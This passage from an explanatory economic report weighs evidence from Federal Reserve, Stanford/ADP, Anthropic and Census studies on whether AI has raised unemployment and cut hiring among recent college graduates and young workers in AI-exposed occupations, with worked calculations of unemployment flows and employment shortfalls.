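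Many graduates with jobs are underemployed, which the New York Fed defines as working in an occupation that generally doesn't require a bachelor's degree. The share rose from 41.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 42.5 percent in the third. Graduates' unemployment fell over the same months, so part of the improvement may have come from people settling for jobs that don't use their degrees. The New York Fed cautions that such jobs aren't necessarily badly paid or unskilled, and some graduates move on from them. Barış Kaymak, an economist at the Cleveland Fed, said in the bank's March 2026 public talk *College Degrees and the Labor Market* that many graduates were also underemployed 20 or 30 years ago.

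Kaymak also used the New York Fed's figures to compare graduates by major. Kaymak split the majors into halves by AI exposure, using scores that a Federal Reserve Board note had converted from occupations to fields of study. In 2024, unemployment was 4.2 percent in the more exposed half and 4.0 percent in the less exposed half. The small difference came mostly from computer science, where 7.8 percent of young graduates were unemployed.

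The figure for computer science fits Cook's account of coders, but it also fits a slump in the tech industry. Engineering and economics also rank high on exposure to AI, and if AI had been the main cause of graduates' unemployment by 2024, the gap between the more exposed and less exposed halves of majors should have been wider. Two more years of data could look different, since the technology and its use have both changed considerably.

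### How unemployment rises without layoffs

People become unemployed and stop being unemployed all the time, and the unemployment rate depends on the speed of both. Let $E$ be the number of people with jobs, $U$ the number of unemployed, $s$ the separation rate and $f$ the job-finding rate. Each month $sE$ people become unemployed and $fU$ find work, and unemployment stops changing when the two flows are equal:

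$$sE = fU.$$

Dividing the unemployed by the whole labor force then gives

$$u = \frac{U}{U+E} = \frac{s}{s+f}.$$

Suppose 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 25 percent of the unemployed find one. The unemployment rate settles at 1/26, or about 3.8 percent. If the job-finding rate falls to 20 percent, the unemployment rate rises to 1/21, or about 4.8 percent, even though workers lose their jobs at the same rate as before. The average search lasts $1/f$ months, where $f$ is the monthly job-finding rate, so it lengthens from four months to five.

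National unemployment rose in roughly the same way. *Immigration and the Unemployment Rate in 2023–2024* (Hernandez Martinez and Panzitta, 2026) attributes most of the rise from early 2023 to late 2024 to a lower job-finding rate.

The formula leaves out people who move in and out of the labor force, who matter a lot for graduate unemployment. A student who finishes college without a job lined up and starts searching adds to unemployment without having lost a job. Suppose 10 people a month lose their jobs, 5 new graduates start searching, and a quarter of the unemployed find work. Unemployment settles at 60 people, because a quarter of 60 is 15. If 10 graduates a month start searching because fewer have a job lined up, unemployment settles at 80, even though the layoff rate and the job-finding rate of the unemployed haven't changed.

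Unemployment among recent graduates can rise in three ways: more of them lose jobs, fewer go directly from college to work, or those already searching take longer to find a job. Studies of worker flows largely rule out job losses as the cause, but their findings conflict on the other two.

### A decline that began around 2000

The study covering the longest period is the Cleveland Fed's *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?*, which Alexander Cline and Kaymak published in November 2025. It uses CPS data from 1976 to 2025 to compare the unemployment rates of 22- to 27-year-olds who had at least a four-year degree and high school graduates of the same age. For decades, the high school group's unemployment rate was about 5 percentage points higher. By July 2025, the gap had narrowed to 2.5 points, close to the record low of 2.4 in March 2024.

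To find out why, Cline and Kaymak measured how quickly each group entered and left unemployment. Their entry rate is the number of newly unemployed people, including those who start looking for work from outside the labor force, divided by the number of employed people. Their exit rate is the share of unemployed people who find a job or stop looking in a given month. The last column of the table shows the unemployment rate that each pair of rates implies, which this report calculated using the formula above.

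| Group and period | Entry rate, % a month | Exit rate, % a month | Implied unemployment, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| College, 1976–2000 | 1.8 | 47.0 | 3.7 |
| College, year to June 2025 | 1.9 | 37.1 | 4.9 |
| High school, 1976–2000 | 3.9 | 41.2 | 8.6 |
| High school, year to June 2025 | 3.9 | 41.5 | 8.6 |

The only rate in the table that changed much is the rate at which college graduates leave unemployment. They now leave more slowly than they did before 2000, and more slowly than high school graduates do. Their average spell of unemployment has lengthened from a little over two months to about two and three quarter months. They enter unemployment about as often as before, and half as often as high school graduates.

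People also leave unemployment when they stop looking for work, so Cline and Kaymak separated them from people who found jobs. The rate at which people stopped looking rose in parallel for both groups, so it can't explain why the gap between them narrowed. The job-finding rate can explain it, because it held steady among high school graduates after 2000 but fell among college graduates until the two rates met around 2019.

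The average rates in the table account for only part of the convergence. They reproduce the old gap of 5 points, but they imply a recent gap of 3.7 points, not the 2.5 that Cline and Kaymak measured. Falling participation may also make young people without college seem better off than they are. Waldron's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* reports that the share of young people in the labor force fell by 2.6 points between 2006 and 2025 among those without college and by only 0.8 points among graduates.

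Cline and Kaymak suspect that a change in employers' demand for graduates is behind the rise. Until 2000, demand for college-educated workers grew faster than demand for others, and the extra pay that came with a degree rose even as more people earned one. Around 2000, demand began to grow at about the same pace for both groups, but graduating classes kept growing, so graduates faced more competition for jobs.

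The timing supports this explanation, since the decline in college graduates' job-finding rate began two decades before ChatGPT and AI cannot account for it. But the decline better explains why college graduates lost their advantage over high school graduates than why their unemployment has risen since 2019. In March 2019, after their job-finding rate had been falling for almost 20 years, only 3.6 percent of college graduates in this group were unemployed.

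In the March talk, Kaymak put the long-run fall in graduates' exit rate at about 10 percentage points in the 25 years after 2000, or 0.4 points a year. At that pace, the rate would have fallen by about 3 points between March 2019 and March 2026. With an entry rate of 1.9 percent, a fall in the exit rate from 40 to 37 percent raises unemployment by about a third of a percentage point, compared with an actual rise of two points. This calculation is rough, and the pace may have varied, but most of the recent increase probably has other causes.

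### Fewer young people going straight into exposed jobs

In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (January 2026), Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco of the Dallas Fed looked for an effect of AI by comparing occupations instead of levels of education. They used the CPS and the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. They sorted occupations into three groups with equal employment, and workers into two age groups, 20 to 24 and 25 to 55. Because the samples are small, they averaged each figure over 12 months.

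The share of young workers employed in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025, the only decline among the six groups. Payroll records also show falling employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs.

Atkinson and Yamco then looked for the change in worker flows behind the decline. Young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to become unemployed. Unemployed people were finding jobs at a lower rate in all six groups, and the drop in the young, exposed group was not unusual. The difference was among people entering the labor force, such as students. The share of young entrants who had a job in their first month, instead of starting out unemployed, held steady in the least exposed occupations but fell in the most exposed ones by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023. That fall didn't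 resemble the pattern of earlier business cycles.

The effect on unemployment was limited at most. If everyone aged 20 to 24 missing from exposed jobs had become unemployed, the unemployment rate for that age group would have risen by less than one percentage point. The group is about 9 percent of the labor force, so the national rate would have risen by 0.9 × 0.09, or less than 0.1 percentage points. Recent graduates could be harder hit because they are more likely than others their age to go into exposed occupations, but Atkinson and Yamco didn't examine them separately. They also warn that the cause may be something else associated with exposure, such as education. Smith (2026) was less hesitant, concluding in a later Dallas Fed article, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, that generative AI had reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently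 than people.

In Anthropic's March 2026 study, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory also found a problem among young people entering the workforce. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30 percent who had none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The unemployment rate was also flat for young workers in exposed occupations. But a graduate who has never worked has no occupation in the CPS, so they also counted how many 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job each month, and in which kind of occupation.

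In unexposed occupations, about 2 percent of young people started a job each month, and this stayed stable. Starts in the most exposed occupations fell away in 2024. Averaged over the whole period since ChatGPT, they were 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. (The chart in the first version had the labels of the two groups reversed, and TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected it on March 8.)

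Unlike the $f$ in the formula, Massenkoff and McCrory's job-finding rate includes people who switched jobs, so it can fall because young workers are staying in their current jobs. Others may have taken a job less exposed to AI or gone back to school. A drop in job starts therefore need not increase the number of unemployed people.

### Longer searches for people from exposed jobs

Two Richmond Fed briefs published in August 2026 reached a different result. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) studied which unemployed people were having more trouble finding work, first grouping them by why they were searching. Job-finding rates had fallen only modestly among new entrants, and much more among people who had lost or quit a job. They concluded that new entrants were not the main source of the decline and excluded them from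 the rest of the analysis.

Workers can also be grouped by their attachment to work. About 55 percent of the population are almost always employed and normally find new jobs fastest. Another 14 percent are strongly attached to the labor force but are unemployed more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the monthly job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points in the first group and by only 2 points in the second. A downturn normally hurts both groups, as in the Great Recession, when their rates fell by 19 and 10 points.

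Borovičková and Macaluso divided workers into quarters by the AI exposure of their current or most recent occupation. Job-finding rates in the four groups had moved together through earlier business cycles, but they diverged from 2023, falling most for people from highly exposed occupations.

The second brief, *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), calculates how much each group contributed to the overall decline between July 2023 and March 2026. People from less exposed occupations accounted for roughly half of it. People who had been steadily employed in highly exposed occupations had the steepest fall of any group, but too few of them were among the unemployed to account for more than about a third. Borovičková and Macaluso attribute the extra fall in this group to AI. The timing and pattern fit that explanation, but the exposed occupations include programmers and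 engineers, so a slump in tech hiring could produce a similar result.

Their exposure scores are another weakness, because they come from a method devised before ChatGPT existed, which matches job tasks to the text of AI patents. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) avoid this problem by using scores designed for language models and by measuring adoption from job ads that list AI skills. They also find that job finding has fallen more for people in exposed, high-adoption jobs than for others, while the change in job losses has been similar. Workers in these jobs still have lower unemployment than others because they lose their jobs less often, but their unemployment rate has risen more. By mid-2026, there were signs that their job finding was recovering.

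Kaymak returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, which compared occupations and found that unemployment had risen more in AI-exposed ones since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't leaving their jobs any faster. This is compatible with the earlier Cleveland Fed result, because a long decline that affects all graduates can coexist with a recent one that affects exposed occupations. It conflicts with Massenkoff and McCrory, who found no clear difference in unemployment by exposure.

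### Why the studies disagree

All of these studies rely on the CPS, and none finds a wave of layoffs. Their findings differ on which people are having trouble.

| Study | Whom it covers | Which job determines exposure | What slowed in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and Yamco | Ages 20–24 and 25–55 | The job a person enters | Young people going straight into work |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Ages 22–25, for job starts | The job a person enters | New job starts |
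| Borovičková and Macaluso | Unemployed people generally | The last job a person held | Job finding by the unemployed |
| Kaymak (2026) | Workers generally, with larger effects among the young | The last job a person held | Job finding by the unemployed |

The results most likely differ because the studies differ in which job they use to measure a person's exposure to AI. A new computer science graduate who worked as a cashier during college, for example, might be unable to find a programming job. The CPS would record this graduate as an unemployed cashier, and the Richmond briefs would count the graduate among workers with little exposure to AI. Some of the decline they attribute to less exposed workers may therefore come from people like this. To avoid this error, Atkinson and Yamco don't use the last occupation of unemployed people.

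The opposite case is a laid-off developer who takes a warehouse job after searching for eight months. The Richmond data classify people by their last job, so this counts as an exposed worker leaving unemployment slowly. The Dallas data use the next job, so it counts as an unemployed person finding work with little exposure to AI. Using the last job is therefore better for detecting trouble among experienced workers, while using the next job is better for detecting it among beginners.

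The finding that new entrants matter little is also compatible with the Dallas result, because Atkinson and Yamco measured the step before unemployment, while Borovičková and Macaluso studied entrants who were already unemployed. Borovičková and Macaluso's sample therefore excludes graduates who go directly from college to a job and those who stay out of the labor force.

Age also matters. Most people finish a bachelor's degree at about 22, so the Dallas group of 20- to 24-year-olds includes many who have no degree and some who are still students. The Richmond briefs cover mid-career workers, who have had time to build the steady job histories that distinguish the hardest-hit group. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Kaymak found slower job finding in exposed occupations especially among young people.

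The exposure scores also differ in which jobs they rank as highly exposed. The most common occupations in the top third of the Dallas ranking are retail supervisors, secretaries and customer service representatives. The Richmond briefs give programmers, financial analysts and engineers as examples of highly exposed workers. If the rise in unemployment is concentrated in technical and professional work, it will be harder to see in the Dallas top third.

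Differences in the dates covered explain less of the disagreement. The Dallas data end in September 2025, but the Richmond groups began to diverge in 2023, well within that period. Later data may have helped Kaymak find a rise in unemployment that Massenkoff and McCrory did not, since their test could detect only differences of about one percentage point or more. Applying both ways of assigning exposure to the same people and months would show how much of the disagreement is real.

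The Dallas and Anthropic results are more relevant to Cook's claim about graduates because they capture people starting their careers. They are also less reliable, because both depend on small samples of young people in the CPS. Neither study separates people with degrees from those without, so the evidence linking AI to unemployment among graduates remains indirect.

### How much of the rise came before generative AI

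Graduates lost most of their advantage over other groups before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their job-finding rate had already fallen to that of high school graduates by about 2019. According to JBizNews, 2026 was the fifth straight year in which their unemployment rate exceeded the national rate, so this began no later than 2022. Kaymak also noticed the unusual gap during the recovery from the pandemic.

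The rise in the unemployment rate itself is harder to date. The Daily Upside describes a New York Fed study in which unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1 percent from 2017 to 2019 and 3.7 percent from 2022 to 2025. The New York Fed researchers argue that the increase began before AI spread rapidly, but a four-year average can't show when in that period the rate rose. Entrepreneur reports that graduates' unemployment rose over the three years to early 2026, which places much of the rise after ChatGPT's release.

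The rise in unemployment among recent graduates isn't necessarily due to AI, because hiring was slowing across the economy in the same years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes the rise to this general shortage of hiring. The evidence most specific to AI is the divergence between workers exposed to AI and those who weren't, which appeared in 2023 in the Richmond data and in 2024 in Anthropic's. AI could therefore have added to the later part of the rise, but it can't account for the beginning.

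The class of 2026 offered a further test because it was the first to graduate after AI tools had become common in many workplaces. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the CPS to follow people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer studying. Because their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, the paper compares the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

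Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in 2026. The rate rose in June and then began to ease, as it usually does, and it did not increase significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young workers without degrees. They also counted people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, in case discouraged graduates had dropped out of the official count. This broader rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

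The result agrees with the decline to 5.2 percent in the New York Fed's data, and it counts against predictions that AI would make 2026 a uniquely bad year to graduate. It is weaker evidence about whether AI had contributed to graduates' unemployment by the time Cook spoke. If AI had already raised their unemployment in 2024 and 2025, those years would be part of the baseline, and an equally bad 2026 would look normal.

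## Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

When Cook spoke, the most prominent evidence on AI and entry-level work came from payroll records. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had risen. By mid-2026 the gap between the two age groups had widened, mainly because employers were hiring fewer young people. But the gap is far larger among clients of the payroll company ADP than in a national survey, and the economists who found it don't claim that AI caused it.

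Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford University, first released their study in August 2025. The full paper in circulation when Cook spoke, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), dates from that November. The title compares young workers to the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Brynjolfsson and colleagues presented the same data at a conference on January 29, 2026, less than four weeks before Cook's speech. She may well have known the study, but that is a guess.

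### What the payroll records cover

ADP runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. The study includes only full-time workers under 70 at firms with pay records for every month since January 2021, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. Using the same firms throughout prevents a new ADP client from being counted as a burst of hiring.

In the November 2025 version, the sample contained 250,000 to 350,000 people aged 22 to 25 each month. The Current Population Survey (CPS) reached 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages, including only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25.

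Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide workers into six age bands: 22–25, 26–30, 31–34, 35–40, 41–49, and 50 and over. They rank occupations by AI exposure, using the GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, and split them into quintiles. Warehouse laborers, housekeepers and forklift drivers are among the largest occupations in the least exposed quintile. Registered nurses and retail salespeople are in the middle quintile. The most exposed quintile includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and chief executives.

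Each quintile contains about a fifth of the occupations, but their shares of workers differ widely. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results monthly, the most exposed quintile had 38.3 percent of the sample's employment in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6.4 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the sample, so even a steep fall in their employment has little effect on total employment in the sample.

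### Three versions of the headline figure

The latest revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) came out in August 2026. Its headline figure is 19 percent. The figure was 13 percent in the first version and 16 percent in the second, but the three aren't directly comparable because the measure changed.

| Version | Data to | Headline figure | What it measures | Kept-pace shortfall |
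|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Relative decline within firms | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Relative decline within firms | not reported |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Kept-pace shortfall | 19% |

The first two headline figures come from a regression that compares the most and least exposed jobs within the same firm, so that a bad year for the whole firm isn't mistaken for an effect of exposure. The new figure measures how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs is below what it would be if it had grown at the same rate as their peers' employment in less exposed jobs.

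The shortfall takes one line to calculate. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 exposed jobs at the start there were 89 at the end, when keeping pace would have meant 110:

$$\frac{1 - 0.11}{1 + 0.10} = \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.81.$$

The shortfall in employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent. By the same measure, it was already 15 percent in the July 2025 data, so it widened by four percentage points in eleven months, not the six that the headlines suggest. Workers aged 35 to 49 had no similar shortfall, and their employment in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10 percent.

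Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the new measure because it "requires no modeling choices." That is slightly overstated, since they still had to choose an exposure score, a starting month and where to divide the quintiles. Their division matches the data. In a comparison of occupations without controls, young workers' employment growth in the second and third quintiles was close to that in the least exposed quintile, but it was 14.5 points lower in the fourth and 17.9 points lower in the fifth.

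The older figures also have an arithmetic problem. The November version reports the regression result as a decline of 15 log points, where a log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm. That is a fall of

$$1 - e^{-0.15} \approx 14 \text{ percent},$$

not 16. Sixteen percent is the rise that would undo it, because $e^{0.15} - 1 \approx 0.16$. The 11.7 log points of the August 2025 version likewise come to a fall of 11 percent rather than 13.

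More seriously, the regression result has since weakened. For the 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in many missing occupations. When they reran the original regression on the new data, the relative decline in the most exposed quintile shrank to 5.3 log points and was no longer statistically significant. The decline in the fourth quintile was 12.8 log points and still significant. The figure that Cook's audience would have known in February 2026 is therefore less secure than it looked then, although the unadjusted gap between exposed and less exposed jobs has kept growing.

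### What a 19 percent shortfall means

Young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell by 11 percent. The rest of the 19 percent shortfall comes from growth in other jobs. Some of that growth may be a result of the decline, if young people who couldn't get an exposed job took a less exposed one.

Suppose there are 100 young workers, 57 in exposed jobs and 43 in other jobs, which was roughly the split in the ADP sample in November 2022. If five people who would have taken exposed jobs take other jobs instead, exposed employment falls to 52 and other employment rises to 48. The ratio is

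$$\frac{52/57}{48/43} \approx 0.82,$$

a shortfall of 18 percent, even though all 100 people are still employed. Every such person counts twice, once as a loss in exposed jobs and once as a gain in the jobs used for comparison.

The decline in jobs exposed to AI took about 6 percentage points off total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, but growth in other jobs made up most of it, leaving a fall of 1.9 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how many workers switched between quintiles of AI exposure. But the records don't count a graduate whose first job is in a less exposed occupation as having switched.

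The shortfall still measures how far young people's work has shifted away from exposed occupations, and a graduate who trained as an accountant and now stocks shelves is worse off despite having a job. Young workers as a group also did badly, since their employment fell slightly while employment in the whole sample rose by about 6 percent. But the number of young people without work because of the shift must be much smaller than 19 percent of those in exposed jobs.

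### Fewer hires rather than more departures

The 2026 version sets out six facts. It measures the size of the young workers' gap and finds that the gap has grown since 2025, but it finds no widespread job displacement across the economy in the records. It also finds that the gap arose through hiring, in occupations where AI does tasks instead of people, and with little change in pay.

To separate hiring from departures, Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where they were absent the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from a firm. They calculate each rate by dividing the 12-month total by the group's headcount a year earlier. Since 2022, both rates have fallen for all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of layoffs in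 exposed jobs would have raised separations there. Young workers' hiring rates fell further in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones.

Employment in an age group can fall without anyone losing a job. Suppose a company has 100 developers aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26 and the company hires 25 new ones. If it cuts hiring to 20, the group falls to 95 within a year, even though every developer keeps working. Most people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so the study compares two largely different groups of people, and the later group found fewer openings.

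A general hiring slowdown, even one not caused by AI, could also hurt young workers more in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, while many workers in less exposed jobs started at 18 and already have a position by 22. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the same divergence appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the data for the younger group are more volatile. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because hiring in the sample has fallen for nearly everyone.

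The result agrees with studies of household data by Atkinson and Yamco and by Massenkoff and McCrory, which found that fewer young people were starting jobs exposed to AI and that layoffs had not risen.

### Jobs where AI replaces tasks

Exposure scores don't distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues use data from the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude. Handing over a task counts as automated use, even if the user keeps pasting in error messages until the code runs. Working with Claude, for example to draft a plan or check work, counts as complementary use.

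They then relate each occupation's employment growth to its automated, complementary and total use of AI together. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automated use. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 40. Complementary use made no clear difference for young workers, but for those aged 41 to 49, growth was 2.4 points higher in occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure.

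Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this age pattern their most direct evidence on mechanism. It is more informative than exposure alone because a general slump in office work would not obviously hit automated occupations harder than others with as much AI use, and do so only among young workers. More recent Claude data from September 2025 to April 2026 give a similar result for automation.

The measure of complementary use is weaker. Occupations in its two lowest groups barely appear in Claude's conversations, so they may score low because hardly any of their workers use AI. General maintenance workers and chief executives both rank among the highest. With the newer data, the relationship between complementary use and young workers' employment is mixed.

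### Little change in pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure, although pay might be expected to fall along with employment if employers wanted fewer young workers in exposed jobs. Hiring fewer juniors raises average pay even if no one's pay changes, so they also looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Pay for those who stayed grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young hires was not obviously related to exposure.

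They offer two explanations for why pay has changed little. Employers may be slow to cut pay and hire fewer people instead. Or AI may be taking over both simple and expert tasks. Losing simple tasks makes a job more skilled and raises its pay, while losing expert tasks lowers its pay, so the two effects could cancel out. The records also leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. If a technology company cut its share grants to new developers, the records would show no change in their pay.

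### Young software developers

Young software developers with degrees belong to both groups Cook named. In the paper's November 2025 version, employment of young developers had fallen nearly 20 percent by September 2025 from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers kept growing. As of July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still reported large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for older developers.

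A large fall among the youngest developers is compatible with the other evidence on coders, because older developers far outnumber them. Crane and Soto found that the total number of coders was still growing slowly, and Indeed's data showed a recovery in software ads made up mostly of senior roles. Cook's statement that demand had declined for coders fits beginners much better than it fits the occupation as a whole.

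Measuring from the late-2022 peak somewhat exaggerates the fall in employment. Pay data also make the fall harder to interpret. After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, although the difference later narrowed. Firms may have cut their lowest-paid junior hires, which would raise average pay. But pay would also rise and hiring would fall if fewer young developers were willing to take the jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't rule out this explanation, which involves a fall in supply rather than the fall in demand that Cook described.

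Customer service representatives, who mostly work outside technology and often have no degree, show an employment pattern by age similar to that of developers. Young marketing and sales managers, whose jobs are one quintile lower in AI exposure, had a smaller decline. Employment trends for stock clerks showed no obvious difference by age, and young health aides gained jobs faster than older ones. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out all computer occupations, their overall estimate barely changes.

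### Book learning and experience

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may affect a 23-year-old accountant and not one aged 45 because the two bring different kinds of knowledge to the job. Beginners offer mostly codified knowledge, which is formal, documented and learned from textbooks and manuals. Language models have been trained on most of it, so AI can replace more of what beginners do. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring, and much of it is not written down. For example, a new accountant knows the rules for valuing inventory, but one with 20 years of experience also knows which client's inventory figures need a second look.

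The November version adds other reasons why employers might cut junior positions first. AI may let an experienced worker supervise or complete more work. Not hiring is also easier than dismissing someone. Firms already have weak incentives to train beginners, because beginners can take their new skills to a competitor. Once AI can do the routine work that used to pay for the training, hiring a beginner may no longer be worth the cost.

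To test the idea, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, use ADP's descriptions of 7,514 job titles to score each job from 1 to 10 on its reliance on codified knowledge and, separately, on tacit knowledge. They averaged the scores by occupation and classified each occupation as high or low on each measure. Employment grew more slowly for 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations high in codified knowledge, and faster for older workers in occupations high in tacit knowledge.

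This fits the theory but is not a strong test of it. The instructions to GPT-5.4-mini listed programming, mathematics and work with computers as codified, and mechanical work, negotiation and leadership as tacit. The codified score therefore comes close to measuring whether a job is office work that people study for. The link between codified knowledge and slow growth for young workers is no longer statistically significant once Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of workers with degrees. The link between tacit knowledge and growth for experienced workers holds under the same control, so that half of the theory has better support.

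Evidence from occupations with few graduates also fits. In those occupations, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30 (40 in the November version), perhaps because experience adds less to what they can do. The study doesn't identify individual graduates, only the share of graduates in each occupation. In occupations where most workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell about as much in less exposed jobs as in more exposed ones. The study is therefore better evidence about entry-level work than about Cook's claim on recent graduates.

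### How far the sample represents the country

ADP's clients are not representative of American employers. The sample has too many manufacturers and wholesalers, too few shops, hotels and restaurants, and very few firms with fewer than 10 employees. It also has a larger share of jobs with high AI exposure than the national surveys do.

The sample includes only firms with records for every month since January 2021, so it leaves out firms that failed and firms that started later. Employment in the sample grew 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice as fast as national payroll employment. If young coders are joining new companies instead of large established ones, they drop out of the data, and their absence looks like job losses. The main results are similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, but small startups remain scarce in ADP's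 records.

Job titles are missing for roughly 30 percent of workers. Where possible, the 2026 version fills these in with the same worker's most recent title or, if there is none, the next one. In the most exposed quintile, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 12 percent with the filled-in titles and by 8 percent without them. Using later titles may exaggerate declines, because it can add people to the count for 2022 but not to the count for the final month, which has no later records. But it should affect less exposed jobs similarly, and employment in those jobs grew under every method.

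The CPS is too small to settle the question, because its monthly estimates for young workers in a single occupation often swing by 20 percent or more. In Atkinson and Yamco's smoothed CPS data, the share of young workers in exposed jobs fell by about 5 percent in relative terms between November 2022 and September 2025. In the November version of the ADP study, young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by 6 percent over the same period. Both measures declined, but they differ too much for a close comparison.

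The American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger annual survey by the Census Bureau, is a better check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to calculate young workers' employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed quintile minus growth in the least exposed quintile. They kept only full-time civilian employees to match ADP's sample.

| Sector, workers aged 22–25 | Gap in ADP sample, points | Gap in ACS, points |
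|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |

In professional, information and financial services, where many coders work, the payroll records and the survey agree closely. Across all sectors, the gap in the survey is about a seventh as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources differ partly because the professional sectors account for 34 percent of young workers in the ADP sample but only 22 percent in the survey.

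Most of the conflict is in education, health and public administration, where the survey's figures are doubtful. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration before the 2024 survey, which altered respondents' weights, and it advises against comparing totals across years. Employment of young workers in the least exposed jobs in that sector fell 12 percent with the published weights but rose 5 percent in a simple count of respondents. Using simple counts throughout widens the survey's overall gap to 4.2 points, still less than a third of ADP's.

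The evidence therefore supports the ADP result well for young people in professional and technical offices, but poorly as a national figure. However, the survey data stop in 2024, and the gap in the ADP sample has grown since then.

### Evidence from government records

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which match employers to their employees from administrative data and so don't depend on which firms choose ADP. The data don't include occupations, so Tucker scored industries within each state for AI exposure and followed workers aged 22 to 24. In the most exposed fifth, their employment fell by a statistically adjusted 12 percent over the 10 quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. The main cause was a drop in hiring.

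By early 2025 the hiring rate in the most exposed industries had largely recovered. This means that the decline had stopped, but it doesn't mean that the lost positions had come back, because the rate divides hires by employment, and employment had shrunk. An industry that once employed 100 young people and hired 50 a year has the same rate if it now employs 88 and hires 44.

Tucker's results support the ADP study on the direction of the change, the age group and the role of hiring. The link between exposure and lower hiring also appears in most sectors, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's large opposite result for education and health. But an industry score is crude because it treats a hospital's receptionists and surgical technicians as equally exposed, although AI could do much more of the receptionists' work.

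The timing is harder to explain. Tucker found that hiring of young workers dropped immediately after ChatGPT was released, before most employers could have used it. In a February 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, with their fullest set of controls, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford lab's dashboard attributes the earlier declines mainly to causes other than AI. Tucker's study and the Brynjolfsson study also both show that young workers' employment in exposed and less exposed jobs was diverging before ChatGPT's release.

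### The authors' own reading

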